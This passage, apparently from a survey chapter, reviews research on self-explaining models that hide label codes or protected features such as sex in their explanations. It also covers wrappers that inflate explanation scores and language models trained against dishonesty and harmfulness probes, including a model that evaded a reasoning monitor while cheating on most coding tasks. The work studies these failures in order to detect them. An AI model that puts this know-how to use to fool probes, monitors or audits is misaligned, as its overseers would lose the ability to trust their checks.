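$$\log p(y \mid \text{selected part of } x) - \lambda \cdot (\text{number of features selected})$$

where $y$ is the correct label. The first term rewards accurate predictions and the second rewards short explanations. Neither requires the selected features to be informative in themselves, so a code can score very well on both.

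Jethani and colleagues proved that if the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution never selects more than one feature. For handwritten digits, the selector can assign one pixel to each of the ten digits and signal its prediction by selecting that pixel. If it selects two of an image's 784 pixels, there are 306,936 possible pairs, enough to also convey how certain it is.

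Training can find such codes. A method called L2X, limited to selecting one pixel per image, classified 96.0% of digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network that saw whole images. A separate evaluator, EVAL-X, was trained on images with randomly chosen pixels hidden, so it learned what any set of pixels indicates about the digit but could not learn L2X's code. Given only the pixels L2X selected, EVAL-X classified 11.4% of digits correctly, about the same as guessing.

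Joint training can also hide a feature that determines which criteria apply. Suppose the bank judges men by their income and women by their debts. The classifier can tell which rule to use from whether it receives income or debts, so the selector never needs to select sex, and the penalty on length favours leaving it out. In artificial data with a switching feature like this, three jointly trained methods selected it in only 24 to 62% of cases, although it mattered in all of them. *Hide&Seek* (2026) shows that L2X and a similar method, INVASE, can still leak information in a more general setting, where the output may depend only on whether a feature is above or below zero.

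Jethani and colleagues' remedy, REAL-X, trains the classifier on random selections so that it can't learn a code, and trains the selector to work with that classifier. REAL-X always selected the switching feature. EVAL-X classified 86.7% of the digits correctly from REAL-X's selections. This test favours REAL-X somewhat, because its classifier has the same training objective as EVAL-X.

Separate training prevents arbitrary codes, but not misleading evidence like "disappointed". Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, took a classifier's verdict on a film review and picked the words in the review most typical of that verdict in the training data. They used the classifier for nothing else, so the words gave no information about how it had reached its verdict. EVAL-X's accuracy was 83.7% with ten words per review and 92.4% with 100, almost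 matching the classifier's own 92.5%. EVAL-X can show that the selected words predict the label, but not that the classifier relied on them.

### Graph networks that explain with irrelevant nodes

Azzolin and colleagues found the same problem in self-explaining graph neural networks, where the selector picks a few nodes of a graph. Their main theorem concerns an anchor set, a set of nodes that appear in every graph, with one node for each class. Because they are always present, these nodes reveal nothing about a graph's class. Let $\phi(G)$ be the correct class of graph $G$, and let $z_y$ be the anchor node for class $y$. The theorem states that the model

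$$e(G) = z_{\phi(G)}, \qquad g(z_y) = y$$

achieves the lowest possible expected loss for five published architectures. It assumes that the graph determines the class and that the selector gives each node either the highest or the lowest possible score.

One example is a dataset of graphs with red and blue nodes, where a graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, neither connected to anything. The selector can count the red and blue nodes, then pick the violet node for a positive graph and the green node for a negative one. The classifier only has to map violet to positive and green to negative. The model then classifies every graph correctly, but each explanation is a single node that is irrelevant to the label. Swapping the roles of green and violet works equally well, so two models with perfect accuracy can give opposite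 explanations.

#### Planting an explanation

The theorem shows that such models exist. The researchers then tested whether a provider could build one on purpose. They chose irrelevant nodes for each class and added a term to the training loss that pushed the importance scores of those nodes towards 1 and the scores of all other nodes towards 0. Besides the coloured graphs (RBGV), they used handwritten digits converted to graphs (MNISTsp), molecules (MUTAG) and sentences labelled by sentiment (SST2P). The planted explanations included background pixels for the digits and punctuation marks for the sentences.

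The table gives each architecture's accuracy with normal training and then with the attack. The F1 score measures how closely the explanations matched the planted ones on correctly classified graphs, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Dataset | GSAT | DIR | SMGNN | F1 score (GSAT, DIR, SMGNN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | 100.0 → 99.1 | 99.8 → 99.8 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 99.7, 99.4, 99.6 |
| MNISTsp | 94.7 → 93.8 | 41.8 → 94.7 | 89.9 → 95.3 | 93.6, 96.3, 94.9 |
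| MUTAG | 80.6 → 79.6 | 76.1 → 77.5 | 79.2 → 78.2 | 95.0, 92.6, 94.9 |
| SST2P | 84.0 → 82.6 | 84.3 → 82.3 | 83.1 → 82.8 | 97.2, 95.8, 59.2 |

The attack lowered accuracy by at most two points, and on the digits it made two of the architectures more accurate. The one poor match, 59.2, came from test sentences that differed from the training data, while the score on sentences like those in training was 96.5. The researchers also planted explanations close to what people would expect, while the model relied on attributes the explanations left out.

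#### Why faithfulness metrics miss it

Faithfulness metrics change part of the input and check whether the prediction responds as it should, but each metric makes only certain kinds of change. One that deletes only connections between nodes will never detect the colour-counting model, because the counts stay the same. Deleting everything except the explanation can fail too. If only the green node remains, blue nodes don't outnumber red ones, so the model still answers "negative".

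Azzolin and colleagues propose the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which allows any graph between the explanation $R$ and the full graph $G$:

$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

Here $d$ measures the difference between two predictions. For example, a positive graph might have three blue nodes and two red ones, with the violet node as its explanation. Removing two blue nodes leaves the explanation intact but reverses the prediction, so the explanation fails.

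There are usually too many such graphs to test all of them, so the researchers limited each metric to 50 changes per explanation. Every explanation in this test was planted, so a perfect metric would have rejected 100% of them. The ranges cover the three architectures.

| Dataset | Delete the rest | Delete the explanation | Swap the rest with another graph's | Delete random connections | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
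| RBGV | 12–32% | 15–27% | 0–3% | 0–11% | 48–49% |
| MNISTsp | 65–93% | 38–58% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| MUTAG | 21–70% | 4–5% | 99% | 70–75% | 94–97% |
| SST2P | 8–51% | 9–44% | 7–14% | 4–14% | 49–62% |

EST was the most consistent, but it still accepted about half of the false explanations on two datasets. Its rejection rate rose to about 65% with more changes per explanation. Rejecting half may be enough to expose a model that always gives false explanations, because the chance of ten in a row passing is about 0.1% if the results are independent.

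EST can also reject honest explanations, because removing nodes from a graph may change the model's prediction for unrelated reasons. Azzolin and colleagues accept these errors in exchange for catching more false explanations. A provider can also pass EST with an explanation that includes too much of the graph. If it includes the whole graph, the test has nothing to remove.

#### Cases without an attacker

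The researchers then trained the same architectures with their usual losses and no planted explanations, but chose settings that favoured short explanations. DIR's explanations contain a fixed share of each graph, and the researchers cut that share from 50% to 1% for the coloured graphs and from 60% to 10% for the sentences.

| Dataset | Architecture | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | What the explanations highlighted |
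|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | DIR (1%) | 98.0% | 70% | Green and violet nodes |
| RBGV | SMGNN | 98.9% | 87% | Green and violet nodes |
| MNISTsp | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | Background pixels |
| MNISTsp | GSAT | 94.7% | 2% | The digit |
| MUTAG | GSAT | 80.6% | 65% | Single atoms weakly related to the class |
| MUTAG | SMGNN | 77.9% | 75% | Single atoms weakly related to the class |
| SST2P | DIR (10%) | 82.5% | 50% | Punctuation and common function words |
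| SST2P | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4% | Emotional words |
| SST2P | GSAT | 84.0% | 0% | The whole sentence |

EST also rejected 59% of GSAT's explanations on the coloured graphs. DIR failed to learn the other two tasks when it could show so little of the graph.

These results are good evidence that label encoding can arise without anyone intending it. They don't show how common it is in practice, because the training favored brief explanations unusually strongly. The outcome also depended on the architecture, since on the digits SMGNN encoded labels in its explanations and GSAT didn't.

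### Scores that a model can inflate

A provider can also leave the explanations alone and train the model to do well on the metric. Hsia and colleagues did this with two scores from ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. Let $p(x)$ be the model's confidence in its original prediction when it reads text $x$, and let $R$ be the explanation:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } R) \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(R) - p(x)$$

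Both should be high if the explanation contains the words that matter. If the model is 70% confident in the whole text and 40% confident without the highlighted words, comprehensiveness is 0.3.

Texts with words missing are easy to recognise. Hsia and colleagues trained a detector to distinguish whole texts, explanations on their own, and texts with the explanation removed. A model wrapped with this detector returns its original prediction for a whole text, but gives 100% confidence for an explanation on its own and 0% for a text without its explanation. This raises the comprehensiveness in the example from 0.3 to 0.7. The scaffolding attack on LIME and SHAP also detects altered inputs, but it uses them to change the explanation, while this method changes only the explanation's score.

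On film reviews, the classifier's F1 score stayed at 92.4, while the explanation scores changed as follows:

| Explanation method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 → 0.89 | −0.11 → −0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | −0.08 → −0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | −0.01 → 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.01 → 0.65 | −0.06 → 0.12 |

Randomly chosen words scored higher with the wrapper than any genuine method did without it. The paper gives the same figures for random words on a second dataset, so one set may be a copying error, but the other rows show the pattern clearly.

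### A measured score and a proved reason

A sufficiency score comes from testing the model on one altered input or a sample of them, whereas a proved sufficient reason holds for every input in the region. The wrapper couldn't fool a verifier, for the same reason that scaffolding can't.

The score also depends heavily on what replaces the features left out of the explanation. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) tests explanations that Anchors produced for handwritten digits. The prediction stayed the same in 98% of cases when an attack made small changes to the pixels outside the explanation, in 91% when random values replaced them, and in only 16% when zeros did.

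For a self-explaining model, the proof has to cover the selector as well as the classifier. A proof about the classifier alone is uninformative, because the classifier receives only the selected features, so they always determine its output. In the first bank example, a man's approval comes with the explanation "income". If a verifier analyses the whole model and changes his sex but not his income, the selector picks his debts instead and the classifier refuses him. Income is therefore not a sufficient reason for the output of the whole model $f$, even though it determines the output of the classifier $g$.

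Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) compare the two standards for graphs in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* and find that common training losses favour the smallest part of a graph that gets the same prediction on its own. A sufficient reason has to preserve the prediction in every graph between that part and the whole. For example, a model might answer "yes" if every node has a neighbour, and the input might be a triangle. A single edge with its two endpoints also gets a "yes", but adding the third node without its edges changes the answer to "no", so one edge isn't sufficient and two are needed. The two standards agree when the label depends only on whether the graph contains some pattern. The analysis assumes that the classifier labels partial graphs correctly, which rules out private codes like green and violet.

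EST uses this stricter standard but tests only a sample of the possible combinations. With 30 nodes outside the explanation, there are about a billion, and the experiments tried 50.

### Training for concise sufficient reasons

Bassan and colleagues trained networks to aim for sufficiency directly. Their network reads the whole input and produces both a prediction and a score for each feature. The features that score at least 0.5 form the explanation. A second pass through the same network keeps those features and changes the others. The training loss is

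$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \cdot (\text{error on the changed input}) + \xi \cdot (\text{total of the feature scores})$$

The second term penalises the network if its prediction changes in the second pass, and the third keeps the explanation short. In the version closest to a formal explanation, an attack searches for the most damaging way to change the other pixels, each by at most $\epsilon = 0.12$.

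| Images | Pixels in explanation | Cases where the prediction survived | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96% |
| ImageNet | 0.5% | 80.9% | −4.7% |

The network produces these explanations almost instantly, whereas the methods it competed with took up to several minutes per image.

The survival figures come from an attack, not a verifier. An attack can miss counterexamples, so the share of explanations that are truly sufficient could be lower than these figures. The gap was large for the additive networks whose explanations had passed only sampling, a weaker test. It is probably smaller here because an attack searches harder than sampling. On ImageNet, even the attack found counterexamples to 19% of the explanations.

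A version trained with random replacements kept an average of about five pixels per digit and filled the rest of the image with random values, yet the network repeated its prediction 99.1% of the time. The same network learns both to choose the pixels and to read the result, so it may again have learned to encode the label in its choice of pixels. The survival rate alone isn't enough to tell whether it did. But the network also makes its original decision from the whole image. If a verifier confirmed that the kept pixels guarantee that decision, they would be a true sufficient reason for it, even if they seemed an odd choice.

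### Adding a hostile selector

Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, discourage codes by adding an opponent. The classifier, Arthur, receives features from one of two selectors without knowing which. Merlin picks features that help Arthur find the right class, and Morgana, the opponent, picks features that might lead it to the wrong one. Arthur can also answer "don't know".

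Suppose the task is to distinguish pictures of boats from pictures of islands, and both kinds contain sea and sky. Merlin could send the sea for a boat and the sky for an island. But Morgana can then send the sky from a picture of a boat, and Arthur will answer "island". To avoid such errors, Arthur has to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky, so Merlin has to send something that distinguishes the classes.

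Completeness measures how often Arthur classifies correctly using Merlin's features, and soundness measures how often Morgana fails to make Arthur name the wrong class. Soundness here is a rate measured on test data, unlike the soundness of a verifier.

#### The bound

The theorem limits how uninformative Merlin's features can be. Take a random input and the feature that Merlin selects from it. The precision is the share of all inputs containing that feature that belong to the same class. If Arthur fails with Merlin's features at a rate of at most $\epsilon_c$ in each class, and Morgana succeeds at a rate of at most $\epsilon_s$, the average precision is at least

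$$1 - \epsilon_c - \frac{k\,\epsilon_s}{1 - \epsilon_c + k\,\epsilon_s / B}, \qquad k = \frac{\kappa}{\alpha}$$

$B$ is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller. The precision gives a lower bound on how much information the features carry about the class. With two equally common classes, $\epsilon_c = 0.05$, $\epsilon_s = 0.02$ and $k = 1$, the precision is at least 93%, so the features carry at least 0.63 of the 1 bit needed to identify the class. With $k = 10$, these lower bounds fall to 78% and 0.23 bits.

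The relative success rate $\alpha$ compares the two selectors and is low if Morgana often overlooks misleading features of the kind that Merlin can find. The other quantity, $\kappa$, measures a quirk of the data that Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate with an example in which $\kappa$ is 6. In class A, six pictures each show a different fish and a seventh shows six different fruits. In class B, six pictures each show one of those fruits and a seventh shows all six fish. Every fish appears once in each class, so no single fish is informative. But if Merlin sends fish for class A and fruit for class B, Arthur is right about six of the seven pictures in each class, and Morgana can fool it on only one in each class.

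Nobody knows how to confirm that $\kappa$ is small for a real dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that neither quantity is extreme, and suggest that even a large $\kappa$ would be hard for Merlin to exploit. In tests on pairs of handwritten digits, the measured precision was always above the bound calculated under this assumption. The bound was close to the measured value when Merlin could show many pixels, but much looser when it could show only a few.

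#### Hiding sex from the explanation

The researchers also tried to make the system discriminate secretly. They used census records with 12 features, trained the model to accept only men, and let Merlin show one feature per person. They then penalised Merlin for showing the sex feature.

| Weight on resisting Morgana | Penalty for showing sex | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Merlin shows sex, and the model accepts only men |
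| 0 | 3.5 | Merlin shows education for men and working hours for women, and the discrimination continues |
| 0.67 | 3.5 | Merlin shows sex despite the penalty |
| 0.67 | 10 | Merlin hides sex, but accuracy falls to 45%, close to chance |

The second row shows the bank's trick from the start of this section, which the model learned in training without being given the code. With Morgana in the game, the model could discriminate by sex or keep sex out of its explanations, but not both.

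The researchers removed relationship and marital status from the data because both are strongly correlated with sex. If those features are included, Merlin can use them to tell Arthur a person's sex. Morgana can't stop this, because a good proxy is informative about the decision. The defence therefore prevents arbitrary codes, but an auditor still has to recognise proxies among the features Merlin shows.

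An auditor could run a separate Morgana against the provider's classifier. This Morgana would have to search at least as well as the provider's Merlin, or the measured soundness rate would be too high. For small tables, the auditor can try every feature set of a given size, since a record with 14 features has only 3,432 sets of seven.

#### Playing the game with concepts

Training the three networks on large images is difficult, and scattered pixels explain little. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) first converts each image into scores for a list of concepts, such as words from image captions. Merlin and Morgana then each select 32 concepts. The table compares this with the pixel version and with an ordinary image network, ResNet-50. COCOLogic consists of photos labelled by logical rules about their contents.

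| Images | Concepts: completeness | Concepts: soundness | Pixels: completeness | Pixels: soundness | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.3% | 99.99% | 15.3% | 96.3% | 81.5% |
| ImageNet | 67.0% | 99.94% | 35.1% | 99.7% | 76.0% |
| COCOLogic | 75.4% | 97.9% | 42.6% | 97.7% | 65.8% |

High soundness means little by itself, since a classifier that always answered "don't know" would score 100%. The concept version is impressive because its completeness is also high. But Morgana was a small trained network, so its failure to find a misleading selection doesn't prove that none exists. Turan and colleagues acknowledge that $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ can't in general be estimated from data, and they treat the theorem as motivation for their method instead of calculating the bound. The explanation also depends on the program that assigns the concepts, which stays fixed during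 training and may not match how a person would use the same words.

They also tested the method on artificial images with a shortcut, such as grey cubes that appear with one class in training but not in the test. When every training image contained the shortcut, the method's accuracy fell by 5.2 points on the test images, compared with 3.7 points for a similar concept-based model trained without the game. When 5% of the training images lacked the shortcut, the method's accuracy fell by 0.7 points and the other model's by 2.3, because Morgana can exploit a misleading feature only if some examples contradict it.

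## Training a model against an explanation-based check

Self-explaining networks can learn to encode the label in their explanations because their training rewards short explanations and accurate predictions. Something similar could happen to any model if its developer trains it to pass a check. Suppose a bank finds sex among the important features of its loan model and trains the model further until sex drops out of the explanations. The model might stop using sex, or it might keep using it while passing the check. The argument for expecting evasion has four premises:

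1. The result of the check affects training.
2. Some model passes the check and keeps the unwanted behaviour.
3. Training reaches that model more easily than an honest one.
4. No independent check catches it.

If all four conditions hold, the bank ends up with a gamed model that it believes is honest. The bank controls whether the check affects training, and there are many known examples of models that pass a check dishonestly. Whether training tends to produce such models and whether anyone would notice depend on the check and the training method.

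### Penalising an importance score

In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks on census incomes, German credit records, bank marketing data and the Florida criminal records. They then trained each network further with an added penalty on its sensitivity to one protected feature, such as gender, race or age. They did this for ten combinations of dataset and feature, using networks with up to nine hidden layers.

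The table shows how many people in the census training data had gender among their five most important features, averaged over ten networks.

| Explanation method | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 1,985 | 0.1 |
| Gradient × Input | 4,485 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 4,511 | 5 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2,904 | 0 |
| SHAP (gradient-based approximation) | 3,821 | 0.1 |
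| LIME | 4,029 | 29 |

The penalty measured sensitivity with gradients, but training with it also produced misleadingly low scores in LIME, which doesn't use gradients. The scores were also low for people outside the training data.

Accuracy on new people fell by two to three percentage points on three of the datasets and by four to six on the German credit data. Between 7% and 19% of decisions changed, so an auditor with the old model's decisions could have seen that the new model was different.

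Dimanov and colleagues also trained networks with the protected feature held constant for everyone, to test whether the penalised networks still used it. The penalised networks were more accurate, which suggests that they did. The penalty also made some networks less fair and others fairer across six measures of fairness, with no consistent pattern. An auditor who saw only the importance scores couldn't have told whether a network had become more or less fair.

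These results support the claim that training can easily produce an evasive model. They don't show that such a model would go undetected, because the comparison with the constant-feature networks revealed the evasion.

Penalties on explanations can also produce real improvements. *Fairness by Explicability and Adversarial SHAP Learning* (Hickey et al., 2020) built penalties from the SHAP values of a second, adversarial model. On artificial, census and credit-scoring data, the resulting models were fairer and still performed well. Hickey et al. linked their penalties to standard statistical measures of fairness, which may be why the models improved. When a penalty closely tracks a model's behaviour, it is harder for training to lower the penalty without changing that behaviour.

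### Saliency maps that point to the right place

In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021) studied the case where developers want a network to look at the right part of an image. They built two chest X-ray tasks, each with a misleading shortcut. In the first, the network had to recognise an enlarged heart, and the shortcut was which of two image collections the X-ray came from. About the sick patients, 90% came from one collection during training and 90% from the other in the test. In the second, the network had to recognise pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-ray was taken from the front or the back.

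The study compared ordinary training with five alternatives. GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) penalise saliency outside a marked region of the image. ActDiff and an adversarial method push the network towards the same internal activity whether the area outside that region is intact or scrambled. The fifth method trains only on images with that area scrambled.

AUC is the chance that the network ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Overlap measures how well the most salient pixels match the marked region, where 1 is a perfect match. The saliency maps here come from integrated gradients.

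| Training method | Enlarged heart: AUC | Overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Scrambled images | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

When the data contained no shortcut, ordinary training reached an AUC of 0.93 for enlarged hearts and 0.76 for pneumonia.

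On the pneumonia task, ActDiff gave the best predictions and the worst maps. GradMask tied for the best maps, but its predictions were no better than chance. That was still an improvement on the ordinary network, which relied so heavily on the shortcut that it scored 0.20, well below chance. GradMask seems to have reduced this reliance without teaching the network to recognise pneumonia.

Viviano and colleagues had first tried the methods on artificial images in which the shortcut was a small mark in one corner. In those images, better saliency maps went with better predictions. They found no such relationship in the X-rays, possibly because the region marked as relevant can contain shortcuts too. For example, two hospitals' images may differ in contrast everywhere, including over the heart. A network that relies on the contrast can then have a perfect saliency map, because the map shows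 which regions affect the prediction but not which features in those regions do.

This result is weaker than a demonstration of evasion, since the networks may not have learned to fool anything. Developers still can't treat a corrected map as evidence that the model has been fixed. The datasets were small and the shortcuts unusually strong, so Viviano and colleagues don't rule out a closer relationship between the two in other settings.

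### Frozen and updated probes

Developers can check a language model with a probe, a small classifier that detects a property such as dishonesty from the model's internal activations. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes as the only training signal for making models less harmful or more honest.

The researchers fitted the harmfulness probes to 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. For each token (a word or part of a word), a probe computes a score $z$ from the activations $h$, and a positive score means "harmful". At each training step, the model wrote new answers and the researchers adjusted its weights to lower

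$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(0,\ 1 + z_k(h_t)\big) + \beta \cdot \text{KL}$$

$T$ is the set of tokens in the new answers and $K$ is the number of probes, either 1 or 16. A token with a score of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the sum, while one with a score of −1 or lower adds nothing. The KL term, weighted by $\beta$, measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary requests have moved from the original model's.

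The researchers mainly compared probes that stayed frozen throughout with probes that they continuously updated. After each change to the model, they trained the updated probes further on its new activations for the same labelled answers.

The experiment used two models that comply with harmful requests: Mistral 7B, which had no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B modified not to refuse requests. The table gives the average harmfulness of their replies to 40 harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. The single probe was linear, and the 16 probes were non-linear.

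| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 1 frozen probe | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| 16 frozen probes | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 1 updated probe | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 16 updated probes | 0.01 | 0.05 |

With frozen probes, the probe penalty fell to zero, but the models still complied with most harmful requests. Updating the probes changed this behaviour, and fitting a new probe from scratch after every step worked about as well. The models trained with updated probes scored at most 0.14 under two standard attacks that try to extract harmful answers, though the researchers didn't design those attacks to defeat this kind of training.

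After training, the models did not always behave as a developer would want, and they openly refused at most 1% of requests. When asked how to make a bomb, the Llama model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Other replies, especially Mistral's, were repetitive or broken text. A harmfulness score near zero therefore shows that the model stopped giving usable harmful answers, but not that it learned to refuse harmful requests.

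The researchers trained Qwen3-14B for honesty and tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict what it says when asked plainly. The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with one linear probe, 70% with 16 non-linear probes and 75% with 16 linear ones. The replies stayed coherent and often challenged a false premise. But the researchers used the same 100 prompts to choose the best version of each model, so these figures are probably somewhat too high. All of the gains also come from training with updated probes, so they don't show whether updating the probes affected honesty.

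The models kept most of their general ability. The researchers selected versions that retained at least 95% of the original model's average score on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following. Results were weakest on instruction following, where Llama's score fell from 0.58 to 0.51.

#### Whether a new probe still works

Training against a probe could also make the property harder for any later probe to detect. To test this, the researchers fitted new linear probes to the trained models and measured each probe's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful or dishonest answer above a random acceptable one.

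| Model | Original | Trained with 1 updated probe | Trained with 16 updated probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

New probes did equally well on the models that had evaded a single frozen probe, scoring 0.88 and 0.90. Fitting a new probe was enough to recover the signal, so the premise that no independent check would catch the evasion is false here.

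This test has limits as a safeguard. It mainly used answers from existing datasets, so it shows that the trained model still represents the difference between harmful and harmless text, but not that a probe would flag the model's own misbehaviour. On the MASK prompts, a new dishonesty probe scored only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards. In one harmless recipe, a new harmfulness probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", so it may respond partly to the topic.

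### Direct and indirect pressure

In the probe experiments, the training gradient passed through the detector. By the chain rule, the gradient of a probe's score with respect to the model's weights $\theta$ is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial z}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial \theta}$$

The factor $\partial z / \partial h$ gives the change in activations that would lower the score fastest. Training can push the activations in that direction even if the model's text stays the same, which puts direct pressure on whatever the detector measures.

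Reinforcement learning usually applies only indirect pressure. The model writes several answers $y$ to a prompt $x$, each answer receives a reward $R(y)$, and training follows the average of

$$\big(R(y) - \bar R\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\bar R$ is the average reward and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes $y$. The reward is just a number, and the formula doesn't contain its derivative. If two answers get rewards of 0.9 and 0.3, training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. It gets no information about how to change the activations behind the second answer to improve its score.

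Indirect pressure can still favour evasion. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) points out that if a model happens to deceive in a way the detector misses, the reward will make it do so more often. The behaviour has to occur by chance before training can reinforce it, although partial successes could lead to it gradually.

#### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

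Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used indirect pressure to reduce false claims by Gemma 3 12B. A larger model with web search first labelled a set of claims and corrections, and the researchers fitted probes to those labels. When a probe flagged a claim as probably false, Gemma could keep, retract or correct it. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and these scores were the reward for 360 training steps.

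The researchers ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the new text, so changes in the trained model's activations couldn't affect the reward. They also multiplied the probe's score by ratings for legibility and relevance, so a garbled or off-topic reply received little reward even if the probe scored it highly.

The frozen copy makes the reward depend only on the text, which also prevents the model from benefiting accidentally from changes in its activations alone. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* says the copy stops the gradient from passing through the probes, but this kind of reinforcement learning wouldn't send a gradient through them anyway.

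The finished system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Most of the reduction didn't come from a change in the model's unprompted behaviour:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the text improve what the model writes next | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions fix individual claims | 13 |

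The last two depend on running the probes while the model is in use and choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Even the original model improved considerably when the researchers added this monitoring and inserted the corrections into the text.

Prasad and colleagues found no sign of evasion. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it hadn't simply become vaguer. The reward probes were just as useful for choosing good corrections when they ran on the trained model's activations, although this comparison used a single training run. The researchers concluded that learning the behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probe, and said further optimisation might change this.

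The researchers' final measure of false claims used the same larger model that had supplied the labels for the probes. This measure could detect a model that had learned to fool the probes, but probably not one that exploited mistakes in the labels. To reduce this risk, they also audited the labels by hand.

*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) studied a coding task where models can cheat by hardcoding the expected answers. It found that combining a penalty from the detector with a penalty for moving away from the original model can produce honest models if both penalties are strong enough.

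#### Training without consulting a monitor

A developer can also try to make a model easier to monitor without rewarding it for passing any particular monitor. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, worked with models that write out their reasoning before answering. They rewarded reasoning that made the model's own answer more predictable:

$$\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt, its own reasoning}) - \log\big(\text{average of } p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt, each sampled reasoning})\big)$$

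In practice, they divided this reward by the length of the answer. If an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 on average across all the sampled reasonings, the reward before that division is $\log 4$, or about 1.4. If the reasoning makes no difference to the answer, the reward is zero. They also limited how far the answers following a given piece of reasoning could change, which discouraged the model from inventing a private code.

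One experiment began with a model that had been rewarded in earlier training for evading a monitor that read its reasoning. The model cheated on 86.3% of programming tasks, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. After the new training, the model cheated on 26.6% of tasks, and the monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 3.9% of honest solutions. So this kind of evasion was partly reversible, although the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating.

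### What carries over to formal explanations

A probe is a statistical classifier fitted to examples, and no theorem connects its score to what the model does. It is therefore not a formal explanation, unlike a sufficient reason, which comes with a proof that the features it names guarantee the model's output. Without experiments that train networks against exact sufficient reasons, we can only infer what such training would do.

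An exact solver provides no gradient for training, but a bank could still use its results to shape a model indirectly. It could reward candidate models whose proved reasons omit sex, or train many models and keep the one with the best reasons. It could also apply gradient descent directly to a verifier's bounds, as certified training does.

Suppose a loan score is $\text{income} + w \cdot \text{sex}$, with sex recorded as 1 or −1, and the bank approves scores above 0. For an applicant with an income of 1, the lowest possible score when sex is free is

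$$1 - |w|$$

With $w = 3$, the bound is −2, so the bank can't prove that the approval holds regardless of the applicant's sex. Gradient descent can raise the bound by shrinking $w$. Once $w$ is below 1, the bound is positive and sex can't change this applicant's decision. As with the probes, the model is trained directly through the check, but here it can't pass without having the property being proved.

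The proof also can't go out of date as a frozen probe can, as long as the verifier analyses the current model each time. A correct verifier therefore rules out models that pass while the proved statement is false, but a model can still pass if the statement is true and the auditor's real concern remains. Training may well select for such models.

The college that admits only men with good grades shows why. Suppose its past decisions are the training labels, there are 500 men and 500 women with good grades, and 90% of the men but only 10% of the women took woodwork. To pass the check, a new model must not use sex:

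| New rule | Disagreements with past decisions | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good grades and woodwork | 100 | 450 | 50 |
| Good grades only | 500 | 500 | 500 |

Training the model to agree with the labels favours using woodwork, because the fair rule disagrees with five times as many past decisions. The check has removed sex from the model but left most of the discrimination in place. A proof that the model doesn't use sex can't correct this, however strictly the college enforces that requirement. The college would have to change the labels or add a requirement about the outcome for women.

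An error in the verifier would make false passes possible again. If a model happened to trigger one, a reward based on the verifier's answer would reinforce whatever caused it. In the networks that Murray tested, rounding errors after ordinary training were too small to matter, but nobody had rewarded those networks for passing the verifier.

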